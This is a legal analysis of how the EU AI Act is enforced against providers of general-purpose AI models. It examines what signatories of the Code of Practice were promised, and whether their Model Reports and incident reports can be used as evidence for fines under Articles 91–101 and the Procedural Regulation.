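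To fine a company for failing to mitigate a risk, the Commission has to find that the company infringed Article 55(1), whether or not it signed the Code. The early stages of an inquiry may still feel like a reversal of the burden of proof to a non-signatory, which has to build its case from scratch and persuade the Commission that its approach is adequate. A signatory can point to the Framework and Model Report it has already sent. A weak explanation from a non-signatory may be a reason to investigate, but it isn't in itself proof that the model was unsafe.

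However, the third sentence of Article 55(2) provides that non-adherents "shall demonstrate" alternative means of compliance, and Article 101 allows fines for infringing the Act's provisions. The Commission could therefore argue that a company infringes the Act merely by refusing to explain itself, even if its safety work is sound. The wording also allows the company to reply that the sentence only describes how to prove compliance with the duties in Article 55(1) and creates no duty of its own.

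A company can also belong to both groups, as xAI does. Under the guidelines, a provider that opts out of a chapter loses the benefits of the Code "in that respect". The same should apply to a company that signs the whole Code and then ignores one Measure. It can no longer rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with the duty behind that Measure, and has to show in some other adequate way that it met the duty, as Meta would.

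A company that doesn't sign the Code can still be compared with it through a gap analysis, which is the company's own list of where it does less than the Code asks or does something different. Latham & Watkins expected the AI Office to look for comparable standards from non-signatories for practical reasons, but noted that holding them to the Code's specific requirements would undermine its voluntary nature. Meta could raise that objection because it never accepted the Code's measures as a description of what it ought to do. OpenAI or Google would have to argue that measures they had accepted in writing went beyond what the law required.

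## What were signatories promised, and what were they not promised?

The Commission gave signatories several assurances, but it never promised to exclude their reports from a case against them. Most of the assurances describe how officials intend to behave, and they appear on web pages and in guidelines that the Commission can rewrite. The only one with the force of law, in Article 101(1) of the Act, affects the size of a fine but does not prevent one.

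### The good-faith year

In its FAQ on signing, the European Commission acknowledged that the Code came out too late for most companies to put all of it into practice before their duties began, and gave the cybersecurity measures in Commitment 6 as an example. It said the AI Office would "not necessarily" consider a signatory to have broken its commitments if the company had not implemented everything immediately after signing. The Office would assume good faith and help the company catch up.

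In a separate set of questions and answers, the European Commission dropped the word "necessarily" and added an assurance to signatories that the Office "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act". This is the firmest assurance they were given, because it extends to the Act itself and contains no "may". But it covers only the year from 2 August 2025. In the same answer, the Commission says that from 2 August 2026 it "will enforce full compliance with all obligations" with fines. The Commission last updated the page on 20 July 2026, the day it adopted its rules of procedure for fining providers.

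Even during that year, the assurance applied only to signatories that had not fully implemented the Code "immediately after signing". That description fits a company that was still tightening access to its model weights in October 2025 well, but not one that had a working system for reporting incidents and decided not to report a death.

The Commission also gave up very little by offering this assurance, since it had no power to fine anyone during that year. Meta, which had not signed, was as safe from fines as OpenAI, which had, until August 2026. *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the Irish law firm William Fry, nevertheless describes a two-tier system in which signatories were "shielded from regulatory scrutiny for a year" and non-signatories had no such protection. (It also misdates the end of the year to 2 August 2025, the day it began.) Signatories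 arguably came under more scrutiny than Meta, because of the documents they had agreed to send. Whether the Commission can now fine a company for what it did in that year is a separate question.

The European Commission made two further allowances for the early period, neither of which depends on signing the Code. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, it promised "particular consideration" for companies that had not placed a systemic-risk model on the market before August 2025. When it enforces the Act, it also plans to take into account that external model evaluation is still developing and that evaluators' methods may be inconsistent. The second allowance has no end date, so a company accused of weak external testing could still cite it.

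### Trust and a narrower focus

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) appeared on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the first list of signatories. They contain the two assurances that companies probably valued most: that the Commission would focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code, and that signatories would benefit from "increased trust". In its invitation to sign, the day before the guidelines appeared, the Commission had presented this focus as a source of "greater predictability and reduced administrative burden".

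The Commission's focus on adherence can help signatories prepare, because they know what officials will check first. But it does not limit what the Commission may do with what it finds. To check adherence, officials will read a company's Framework and compare it with the Model Reports, so this assurance makes the company's own documents central to any inquiry.

The promised trust is also conditional. According to the guidelines, signatories earn it because they "will be transparent about the measures they implement". A company that sends evasive reports or ignores its own Framework gives the Commission a reason to withdraw it. The guidelines give trust no legal effect. In practice it probably means fewer formal requests for information, since the Commission warned non-signatories to expect more of them.

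According to the FAQ, a signatory may withdraw its signature at any time, and if the Code changes, it can decide whether to sign the new version. But the FAQ mentions no way for a signatory to take back documents that the AI Office already has.

### Dialogue first

The most recent assurance dates from the weeks around the start of enforcement. In the European Commission FAQ entry *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice". It adds that "in one important way, nothing changes in August", because the dialogues will continue and perhaps intensify. The Office may use its formal powers where dialogues "are not sufficient".

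WSGR Data Advisor told clients that dialogue was the Office's preferred initial tool, but said it was difficult to predict how the Office would use its powers. That caution seems right, because the AI Office alone decides when dialogue is no longer sufficient. It also describes the dialogues as a way "to assess compliance", so a company that talks freely in one is talking to its supervisor about whether it has broken the law. The entry refers to providers in general, so the assurance is not specific to signatories.

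The European Commission did not make this preference a rule in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) (the Procedural Regulation), which governs model evaluations and fining proceedings. Article 5(2) allows the Commission to use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings. Article 5(3) also allows it to order urgent interim measures at that stage, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and it makes a prima facie finding of an infringement (one based on a first look at the evidence). It does not have to hold a dialogue before either step. An incident report could well provide the evidence for the prima facie finding.

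Before fining the company, the Commission sends it preliminary findings, which serve as a formal warning, and the company has at least 21 days to reply in writing. By then, the Commission has usually gathered most of its evidence.

### How much does signing reduce a fine?

Article 101(1), in the consolidated text published by the European Commission, requires the Commission to take into account commitments "made in relevant codes of practice" when it sets the amount of a fine. If the Commission fined a signatory and ignored its commitments, the company would have a good ground for challenging the amount in court.

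However, the Article does not fix an amount or require the commitments to count in the company's favour. Under the guidelines, the Commission "may" treat commitments as a mitigating factor, "depending on the specific circumstances". This specifies that they would count in the company's favour, but it is weaker than the Article's duty to take them into account. The news site PYMNTS quoted a slightly more positive version, in which the commitments "may" count "favourably".

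The two texts also differ in that Article 101 refers to commitments a company *made*, while the guidelines refer to commitments it *implemented*. The guidelines therefore offer nothing to a company that signs the Code and then ignores it. The Commission could even try to count the broken promise against the company. Article 101 does not clearly rule this out, but it would make signing riskier than not signing, and the Commission wants companies to sign.

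Suppose a signatory with a turnover of EUR 20 billion implements the Code faithfully, except that it releases a model without properly testing the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The maximum fine is EUR 600 million, and the Commission initially considers EUR 200 million appropriate. It could then reduce the fine to EUR 120 million or EUR 190 million because of the company's good record, or decide that the omission was too serious for any reduction. All three outcomes seem compatible with Article 101, as long as the Commission considers the commitments and explains its decision.

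The Commission makes a firmer promise in EU competition law. Its leniency notice offers full immunity from fines to the first company that reveals a cartel and meets the conditions, and reductions within set percentage ranges to companies that come forward later. A lawyer can therefore estimate in advance how much confessing would reduce a company's fine. Neither the AI guidelines nor the Procedural Regulation contains anything similar.

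### "Not an admission of wrongdoing"

The assurance that sounds most like protection concerns serious incident reports. In the final recital of the Code's Safety and Security Chapter, signatories accept that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". *Code of Practice*, an unofficial website by one of the chapter's vice-chairs, reproduces the chapter in full (Zacherl, 2025). Independent experts wrote this assurance and companies signed it. The Commission neither wrote nor signed it, though it later confirmed that the Code as a whole was adequate.

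The statement almost certainly originates in the Code, although lawyers have sometimes attributed it to the Commission. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, act legal does so while discussing the Commission's template for incident reports, which was published on 4 November 2025 according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. But the firm then paraphrases the rest of the same recital, which suggests that the Code is the original source whether or not the template repeats the statement. The statement does not come from the guidance on high-risk systems either, which the European Commission (2025) drafted for incidents that companies report under Article 73 of the Act and which does not cover reports on general-purpose models.

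The recital protects companies less than it seems to. It means that nobody should treat filing a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but it does not cover the facts in the report. Similarly, drivers who report an accident to the police do not admit that they caused it by reporting it, but if they say they were driving at 80 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, the police can use that information.

Similarly, suppose a company reports that criminals used its model to attack a hospital, and its root cause analysis shows that users had bypassed the same safeguard three times in the previous two months and that the company had left it unchanged. The Commission could use the report as evidence that the company knew of a weakness and did nothing, and argue that it therefore negligently failed to mitigate a systemic risk. Nothing in the recital prevents this use of the report, although the Commission could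 not argue that the company admitted an infringement by reporting.

The Code could have explicitly barred the AI Office from using signatories' information to fine them, since it includes a much stronger protection for outside evaluators. Under Measure 3.5, signatories that give independent evaluators access to a model after its release may use the results only to assess and reduce systemic risk. They also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. Both the use restriction and this safe harbour protect evaluators against companies.

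The Procedural Regulation also has a use restriction, and it too binds the companies. Under Article 8(10), a company may use documents obtained from the Commission's file only for the proceedings in question or related cases under the Act. The Regulation places no such limit on the Commission's use of a company's reports. Under Article 8(5), the limits on file access in that paragraph do not prevent the Commission from disclosing and using "information necessary to prove an infringement". How this fits with the Act's confidentiality rules is a separate question.

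act legal was also unsure whether the no-admission principle would hold in practice. It compared the principle with data breaches under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, where a notification "does not automatically lead to sanctions". That is a fair description of incident reports under the AI Act too, provided one notices the word "automatically".

The Code contains one modest protection for other documents. Under another recital of the safety chapter, information about future developments and business activities "will be understood as subject to change". If a company forecasts in its Framework that none of its models will reach a certain risk tier before 2028, and one does in 2026, the AI Office should not treat the forecast as a broken promise, though it could still ask whether the forecast was careless.

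### The assurances side by side

| What signatories were told | Where | Until when | How firm | What is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Office will assume good faith if implementation is incomplete just after signing | FAQ and Q&A on the Code | 2 August 2026, according to the Q&A | "Not necessarily" a broken commitment in the FAQ, "will not reproach" in the Q&A | Immunity from fines after that date |
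| Enforcement will focus on adherence to the Code | Guidelines, FAQ and invitation to sign | No end date, but the Commission can change its policy | A statement of policy | A restriction on how the Commission uses what it finds |
| Signatories will enjoy increased trust | Guidelines and FAQ | No end date | A prediction with no legal effect | A limit on formal requests |
| Dialogue is a first tool of choice | 2026 FAQ, for all providers | No end date | A preference | A duty to talk or warn before formal steps |
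| Commitments under the Code count when the Commission sets a fine | Article 101(1) of the Act | Until the legislators amend the Act | Binding | A guaranteed discount |
| Commitments that a company has implemented may reduce a fine | Guidelines | Until the Commission amends or withdraws them | "May", depending on the circumstances | A scale of reductions |
| Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing | Recital of the safety chapter | No end date | An understanding among signatories | A bar on using the contents as evidence |

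### Can a company hold the Commission to its word?

Before publishing the guidelines, the European Commission said they "will not be binding" but would show how it would interpret and apply the rules. It has also reserved the right to amend or withdraw them. It is still not free to ignore them, because the Court of Justice held in *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a cartel case, that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes rules of conduct and announces that it will apply them. If it then departs from those rules in an individual case, it risks breaching general principles of EU law such as equal treatment and the protection of legitimate expectations.

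The principle of equal treatment could help a signatory in practice. If the Commission reduced one company's fine because that company had implemented the Code, but refused a reduction to another with the same record, it would have to justify the difference. The Court gives less protection to companies that merely expect a policy to continue. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, it accepted that the Commission could raise the general level of fines, even for past conduct, because companies should have taken that possibility into account.

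To rely on a legitimate expectation, a company must also show that it received precise, unconditional and consistent assurances. Phrases such as "not necessarily", "may" and "depending on the specific circumstances" make an assurance conditional. The Q&A's statement that the AI Office "will not reproach" signatories comes closest to meeting the test, but its wording differs from the FAQ's, and it was limited to a single year. It is also unclear how much weight a court would give to a web page that the Commission can edit at any time.

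None of these assurances deals with evidence. Even if they were fully binding and the Commission followed the guidelines exactly, it could still quote a signatory's own Model Report in its preliminary findings against that signatory.

### What companies and campaigners asked for

Arguments over the drafting of the Code were mainly about what companies would have to do and disclose. In submissions, industry objected to measures that would have made companies prove their compliance without being asked, which it saw as reversing the burden of proof. PYMNTS reported that AI developers also wanted to pick and choose parts of the Code, while many in the creative industries were wary of this. The Code allows this only by chapter, so a company can opt out of a whole chapter, as xAI did with transparency and copyright.

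Others pressed for tougher enforcement. Andrews reported that Brando Benifei, one of the members of the European Parliament who had led its work on the AI Act, wanted robust oversight and real consequences for companies that don't comply. The chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the safety chapter published a statement, reproduced on Zacherl's site, calling on the Commission to provide a safety unit of 100 people, regular updates to the Code, and a secure channel that lets whistleblowers communicate anonymously. They expected the AI Office to receive "unique information" from companies and urged it to use this information in international discussions while respecting trade secrets. They did not ask for any limit on using the information in enforcement.

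A better opportunity to ask for protection came between 12 March and 9 April 2026, when the Commission consulted on its draft Procedural Regulation (CMS, *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings*, 2026). Two large trade bodies replied: CCIA Europe (2026), which represents computer, communications and internet companies, and BSA (2026), a software association whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and IBM. Both asked for stronger rights of defence and narrower access to models, but neither asked the Commission not to use companies' reports as evidence.

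The trade bodies were more worried about who else might get the information. CCIA Europe argued that the draft would let other parties see source code and trade secrets in the Commission's file, and wanted access on a need-to-know basis. BSA feared the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It pointed out that the Code lets signatories give outside evaluators access without handing over the weights, and argued that the Commission should keep to the same standard. BSA was trying to use the Code to limit the Commission's powers. It failed, and access to weights is still on the list in Article 2 of the final text.

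Civil society and users mostly wanted more scrutiny. Uuk's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, backed broad access and urgent interim measures, and asked the Commission to publish summaries of its evaluation findings. He also warned of a chilling effect on businesses that build on a model, which may be too afraid of losing access to complain about its provider, so he wanted the Commission to keep their identity confidential. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) supported scrutiny on behalf of insurers and pension providers that use the models. But it found the power to reopen closed cases too open-ended, because a change in systemic risk may have nothing to do with what the provider did.

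| Request | Who made it | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| At least four weeks to answer preliminary findings, and up to two months in complex cases | CCIA Europe | At least 21 days, up from 14 in the draft |
| An oral hearing and an independent hearing officer | BSA | Written observations only |
| A structured dialogue before any request for access to a model | BSA | No such duty |
| No interim measures against model providers | CCIA Europe | The Commission can order them before it opens proceedings |
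| Interim measures after the opening of proceedings as well | Uuk | Not included |
| A way to object to the choice of an independent expert | CCIA Europe | Providers can submit reasoned observations |
| Dismissal of experts who lose their independence | Uuk | The Commission may end the appointment |
| Confidential identity for complainants | Uuk | No specific rule |
| Tighter limits on reopening closed cases | CCIA Europe and Actuarial Association of Europe | The Commission can still reopen them, for example after a significant change in a model's systemic risks |

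The trade bodies may have said nothing about a use restriction for legal reasons. CCIA Europe argued that an implementing regulation cannot go beyond the powers in the Act. By similar reasoning, it would be hard for such a regulation to stop the Commission from using evidence that the Act allows it to use. A proper restriction would probably have required an amendment to the Act. Asking for such a restriction in public is also awkward, because it sounds like asking to admit violations without being punished.

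### Should reports be shielded?

The case for a shield is that companies will otherwise write worse reports. The AI Office needs to know about near misses and failing safeguards in time to prevent harm, and often only the company can tell it. The Code gives companies plenty of discretion over what to report. They report "to the best of their knowledge", in a level of detail that suits the severity of the incident, and include patterns of near misses only if they can reasonably assume a connection. A lawyer who expects the report to be used in a fining decision will leave out anything doubtful. The Office would then learn little from the reports, even if they arrived on time. Uuk's concern about frightened complainants applies here too, although he did not extend it to providers.

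Existing penalties for withholding information are the usual reply to the candour argument, but they answer it only in part. A company that fails to report a serious incident breaches Article 55(1)(c), whether or not it signed the Code. Under Article 101(1)(b), the Commission can also fine a company for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". But that provision most naturally covers answers to formal requests, and it is debatable whether it extends to a Model Report that a signatory sends unprompted. Even if it does, the threat of a fine can enforce a minimum of disclosure but can hardly make a company volunteer its doubts about a safeguard that has so far worked.

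Opponents of a shield can answer that it would make parts of the Act unenforceable. Much of the evidence about how a company tested its model exists only inside the company. If its reports could not serve as evidence, a company that discovered a breach could protect itself from a fine by reporting the damaging facts before anyone else found them, and a more thorough report would give it more protection. A shield would be especially odd for Frameworks and Model Reports, since one of the Code's stated objectives is to help the AI Office assess compliance. It would also be hard to justify fining a non-signatory on the basis of facts that a signatory could prevent from being used against it by reporting them.

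A shield narrow enough to leave the Act enforceable would probably not make companies much more candid. Supporters might propose a law that bars the Commission from citing the report itself but allows it to follow up what it learned there. In the hospital case, the AI Office would read about the three earlier failures, request the company's logs under Article 91, and build its case on those. This would avoid blanket immunity, but companies would then argue in court about which documents the Office would have found without the report. And a company that expects its report to prompt a request for its logs has little reason to be franker in it.

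A published discount on fines for prompt and complete reporting looks more promising. It would give companies a reason to be frank, and the Commission would give up part of a fine but keep its evidence. Article 101(1) already requires the Commission to consider commitments made under the Code, and reporting serious incidents is one of them. The Commission could therefore announce the discount in its guidelines without an amendment to the Act.

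## How would a report become evidence for a fine?

The Commission could quote a company's Model Report in a fining case without asking the company for it again. The only steps it must take are to open proceedings, send the company its preliminary findings, give it time to reply and adopt a decision. It will usually want more evidence, because a report written to justify a launch seldom proves an infringement by itself. It can demand further documents, test the model or order changes to it, but each power has its own conditions.

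### Monitoring and dialogue

The AI Office first reads a report as part of its monitoring. Article 89(1), as worded on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 89* page, allows it to take the "necessary actions" to monitor compliance with the Act, including adherence to codes of practice. According to the European Commission's *Recital 162* page, the Office should be able to investigate possible infringements on its own initiative, "following the results of its monitoring activities". A recital is part of the preamble and isn't binding, but this one makes it hard to argue that officials must disregard a Model Report when they move from monitoring to investigating.

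A complaint can lead the AI Office to the relevant part of a provider's report. Businesses that build on a model may complain about its provider, and the European Commission asks them to give reasons and, where possible, enclose evidence. If a business complains that a safeguard fails, the Office can check what the provider wrote about that safeguard before the model's launch.

The Office will often first raise its doubts with the company informally, in a technical compliance dialogue. Under Articles 91, 92 and 93, it may also hold a "structured dialogue" before using its powers under each article, but it does not have to. One stated purpose of the structured dialogue in Article 92(7) is to gather more information on a company's internal testing and safeguards, so the Office can use it to collect evidence as well as to settle matters. Neither these articles nor the Procedural Regulation prevents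 the Office from using a company's statements in a dialogue in a later case.

### What the Commission needs before each step

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the powers to request information, evaluate models and request measures as designed to escalate in sequence. Officials will probably proceed that way, but the law requires only parts of that sequence.

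| Step | Main condition | Formal step that must come first |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information, Article 91 | The Commission wants the provider's documentation, or needs other information to assess compliance | None |
| Evaluation to assess compliance, Article 92(1)(a) | Information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient | A request under Article 91 and consultation of the AI Board |
| Evaluation to investigate systemic risk, Article 92(1)(b) | The model is in the systemic-risk class, and typically the scientific panel has issued an alert | Consultation of the AI Board |
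| Request to mitigate a risk, Article 93(1)(b) | Serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk | An evaluation under Article 92 |
| Request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, Article 93(1)(c) | Necessary and appropriate | None stated |
| Interim measures, Article 5(3) of the Procedural Regulation | Urgency, and an infringement at first sight | None, but the Commission must act before it opens proceedings |
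| Fine, Article 101 | An intentional or negligent infringement | Preliminary findings and an opportunity to reply |

Article 5(2) of the Procedural Regulation confirms that the Commission can use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 before opening proceedings. A company may therefore have answered several requests and opened its model to outside testers before it learns that the Commission is considering a fine.

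#### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the Commission may request the documentation a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may answer for a company, but the company remains responsible for what they supply.

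An investigator who has read a Model Report would naturally ask next for the material behind it, such as the full test logs, drafts of the risk estimate or the minutes of the meeting that approved the launch. If the report mentions a weakness, even in a single sentence, the Office knows exactly what to ask for.

#### Evaluations

If the answers are not enough, the Office can test the model after consulting the AI Board. The Commission may appoint independent experts to run the tests and may demand access to the model, including its source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page.

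Under the European Commission's Procedural Regulation, this access may include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to disable logging that would record what the testers do. The decision must specify the technical means and the deadline, and the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". PPC Land (2026) reported that the business association AI & Partners objected to the draft, saying that employee-level access was an inconsistent standard because it depends on the provider, and that companies had no way to contest the terms before complying. The final Regulation keeps employee-level access and adds no procedure for contesting the terms before complying.

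The Commission can use an evaluation to check what a company has said about its model. If a Model Report gives a filter's success rate as 98%, testers can repeat the test and try attack methods the company left out.

#### Requested measures and binding commitments

Article 93 limits what the Commission can do with a report alone. In the version on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the first ground allows the Commission to request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but not with Article 55, which contains the safety duties. To make a company repair a safeguard, the Commission has to use the second ground, which requires an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A company's written admission that the safeguard is weak doesn't replace the evaluation. Fining the company for the same weakness requires no such evaluation, so it is formally easier than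 ordering the repair.

The third ground is odder still, because the Commission can request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model wherever this is "necessary and appropriate", and the text doesn't require an evaluation first. A court would probably expect strong evidence before upholding such a drastic measure.

Article 94, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page, also gives providers general procedural rights at this stage by applying Article 18 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance. Article 18 requires an authority to state the exact grounds for a measure and to give the company at least ten working days to comment, unless the matter is too urgent.

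A company can try to end the matter by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission may then make them binding and declare that there are "no further grounds for action". Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation without a finding of infringement. The comparison may overstate the protection for providers, because Article 93(3) covers commitments to mitigate a risk in the future and leaves open whether the declaration also rules out a fine for the period before the company made them.

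#### Interim measures

An incident report could lead to interim measures faster than to a request under Article 93, because no evaluation has to come first. The Commission can keep a model off the market on the basis of a prima facie finding, but only before it opens proceedings, so it has a reason to delay opening them while a danger is acute. The legal basis for interim measures is open to challenge, because Articles 91 to 93 don't mention them and Article 101(6) authorises the Commission to adopt only "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fining proceedings. Article 101 also doesn't expressly provide a fine for ignoring an interim measure, since its third ground for fines covers only measures requested under Article 93.

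### From the opening of proceedings to the court

The Procedural Regulation sets no threshold of suspicion for opening proceedings. Under Article 5(1), the Commission "may" open them over any conduct for which Article 101 allows a fine. If it later finds no grounds for a fine, it must close them by a decision. If a downstream business started the case by complaining, the Commission must hear that business first.

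The Commission can reopen a closed case, for instance if the company breaks its binding commitments or the closure rested on "incomplete, incorrect, or misleading information". The second ground isn't limited to answers to formal requests, and the company doesn't have to be at fault. Suppose the Commission closes a case because a Model Report gave a filter's success rate as 98%, and it later turns out that the company had accidentally tested the filter on examples used to train it. The Commission could then reopen the case.

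If the Commission continues, it sends the company its preliminary findings. The company also receives the documents mentioned in them, including its own report, subject to the rules on access to the file. It has at least 21 days to reply in writing and can include evidence with its reply. It can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline expires. The Commission may disregard anything that arrives late.

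The reply may be up to 50 pages long, with at most 4,700 characters per page. Annexes don't count toward the limit if they serve purely as evidence, so a company can attach a long Model Report in full and use its 50 pages to explain it. This matters when a report contains a damaging sentence but otherwise documents careful testing. The reply must itself be "correct, complete and not misleading".

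The Commission then adopts its decision. The company has two months to challenge it in the EU courts, normally starting in the General Court. A challenge carries a risk because Article 101(5) allows the Court to increase the fine.

All this could take years. Christoph considers the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the closest precedent. The Commission opened its first case against X under that law in December 2023 and fined the company EUR 120 million in December 2025.

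### Proving intent or negligence

To impose a fine, the Commission has to prove that the company infringed the Act "intentionally or negligently". Article 101 doesn't define either word, and no court has yet applied it. But EU competition law uses the same phrase, which the Court of Justice explained in *Schenker* (2013). A company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was anti-competitive, even if it didn't know that it was breaking the law. Mistaken advice from a lawyer doesn't excuse the company. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the Court applied a similar test to data protection fines and added that the authority doesn't have to show that the company's management knew of the infringement.

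The courts would probably start from the same test under the AI Act. The Commission would then have to show that the company could not have been unaware that its testing or safeguards were inadequate. It wouldn't have to show that anyone at the company thought the launch was illegal.

#### How a Model Report can prove knowledge

Few documents could prove a company's awareness as directly as a Model Report. If the company honestly describes the limitations of its safeguards and the conditions under which its justification for the launch would fail, the report is a record of what it knew and when.

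The company would also find it difficult to dismiss the report as one employee's opinion, as it might an engineer's email, because the report is made on behalf of the whole company. Samwald and colleagues call a Model Report "confirmed" in the glossary of the Code's safety chapter once it has received the approvals required by the company's governance procedures. Commitment 8 also requires the company to assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level, up to its management body.

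EU courts would give considerable weight to an admission in a report. In competition cases, they don't restrict evidence to a fixed list of types, and they look mainly at how reliable a document is. In *JFE Engineering* (2004), a cartel case, the court now called the General Court held that statements against the interests of the person making them are in principle particularly reliable. A company makes such a statement if it writes "we have not tested this" in a report meant to defend its model.

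Even an admission may not be enough to prove a breach. If a company writes that it didn't test a safeguard, the Commission has proof that no test took place, but the safeguard may have worked. Whether the omission breaches Article 55 depends on how serious the risk was, what else the company did and what a careful developer would have tested.

#### How it can show diligence

The same report can be a company's best defence against a charge of negligence. It describes the tests the company ran, the safety margin it applied, the outside evaluators it consulted and its reasons for accepting the remaining risk. Since the company wrote it before anything went wrong, the Commission can't easily dismiss it as an after-the-fact excuse. If attackers later misuse the model in a way nobody had foreseen, a report showing that the company searched seriously for such misuse, with the best methods available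 at the time, would support its claim that it took proper care. The chapter's recitals also help a company accused with hindsight, because they describe finding effective safety methods as "an evolving challenge".

The defence works best when the company explains its decision in the report. "We did not test the filter in Maltese because it performed equally well in 30 other languages" suggests that the company made a judgement, whereas "We have not yet tested the filter in Maltese" suggests that it ran out of time. The records of key decisions that signatories keep under Measure 10.1 can confirm either impression.

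A company might also argue that it told the AI Office about the weakness and the Office did not object. This is a poor defence to the infringement itself, because nothing in the Act or the Code treats receipt of a Model Report as approval. A legitimate expectation also requires a precise assurance, and silence falls far short of that. The argument might still persuade the Commission to reduce the fine, since the company did not hide the problem.

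Leaving the weakness out of the report wouldn't make a company innocent. If a careful developer would have noticed that a filter needed testing, a company that never thought about it is negligent too. The Commission would then have to prove what the company should have known, from the Code, from the practice of other developers or from its own experts. That is more work than quoting the company's own report, so the real legal disadvantage of candour is that it makes negligence easier to prove.

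### Does the misleading-information offence cover unprompted reports?

Article 101(1)(b) allows a fine for failing to comply with a request under Article 91, or for having "supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The European Commission's consolidated text doesn't specify who must have received the information or whether anybody must have asked for it. If the second ground applies without an Article 91 request, a company can be fined for a misleading Model Report even if the model is safe.

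The best argument for this broad reading is that Article 101(1)(b) lacks an express limit found in a similar offence elsewhere in the Act. Article 99(5), which covers information given to national authorities and notified bodies (the organisations that certify products), applies only to information supplied "in reply to a request". The Digital Services Act also expressly ties its offence to requests. A lawyer for the Commission would say that the legislators knew how to write this limit and chose to leave it out of Article 101(1)(b). The purpose of the rules also supports this reading, because the AI Office relies heavily on reports that it didn't request.

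The structure of Article 101 favours the narrow reading. Its last three grounds for fines each cover a failure to cooperate with a formal power: requests under Article 91, measures under Article 93 and access under Article 92. It would be strange if half of the first of these grounds covered everything a company sends to the Commission. Article 91(4) also obliges the Commission to warn a company of these fines when requesting information, and a company that sends a Model Report without being asked receives no such warning.

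The word "incomplete" is also hard to reconcile with the broad reading. An answer is incomplete if it leaves out something that was requested. A voluntary report does not respond to a request, so the Commission would have to judge it against the list of contents in the Code. A company could then be fined for omitting an item that only the Code requires, although the Commission has said that the Code imposes no obligations. OpenAI would risk a fine with every report it sent, a risk that Meta could avoid by sending nothing.

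Legislators can also expressly penalise false statements made outside formal requests. The EU Merger Regulation allows fines for misleading information in a merger notification as well as in answers to the Commission. In 2017, the Commission fined Facebook EUR 110 million for giving misleading information in both its notification and its answers when it bought WhatsApp.

A possible middle reading is that the offence covers any information the law obliges a company to give. This would include serious incident reports under Article 55(1)(c) but exclude Model Reports. The choice of reading matters little for incident reports, though, because a company that conceals the cause of an incident has probably failed to report "relevant information" and so infringed Article 55 itself.

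The narrow reading seems better for Model Reports, mainly because a rule that imposes heavy fines should be clear to the people it applies to. But Article 99(5) gives the Commission an argument that a court could well accept. Under either reading, the Commission could fine a company only if the company acted intentionally or negligently. A forecast that turns out wrong, or a test result that a careful company had no reason to doubt, wouldn't be enough.

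A provider of general-purpose models that misleads the Commission faces the same maximum fine as one that releases a dangerous model: 3% of turnover or EUR 15 million. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% of turnover or EUR 7.5 million for failures over information and access, but Article 101 contains no such tier. Those figures match the ones in Article 99(5), as the overview in Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* shows.

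### Why ask for a document the AI Office already has?

The doubt about Article 101(1)(b) gives the AI Office a good reason to request a Model Report it already has. The offence clearly applies to a company's answer to a request under Article 91. The Office could ask the company to resend the report and confirm that it is still accurate and complete. A company that had exaggerated its test results would have to either correct them, which would reveal the exaggeration, or repeat them and risk a fine for the answer.

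Article 92 provides a second reason to make a formal request. The Office may evaluate a model to assess compliance only where the information gathered "pursuant to Article 91" is insufficient. A report that a company sent under the Code wasn't gathered under Article 91, so an inadequate report doesn't meet this condition. If the Office went straight from an inadequate Model Report to an evaluation, the company could object that the Office should have requested information under Article 91 first. One formal request deals with that objection. The Office doesn't need to make one when it wants to investigate a systemic risk under Article 92(1)(b), but officials may prefer to have both grounds available.

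A request also establishes which version of a Model Report is the evidence. Companies update these reports, sometimes several times a year, and a case about a launch in March needs the version the company relied on then. Because the request has to state its purpose, the company can't claim later that it sent the document only to help the Office understand its technology. The request also restarts the limitation period for fines.

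A company that refused to send a report because the Office already had it would risk a fine for failing to answer. Article 91 lets the Commission request documentation drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and only "additional information" has to be necessary for assessing compliance. The company could argue that a Model Report is drawn up under the Code rather than those articles, so it counts as additional information, and that a second copy is hardly necessary. But signatories write Model Reports to show that they comply with Article 55, so that argument could fail. Most companies would presumably just send the report again.

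### An invented case

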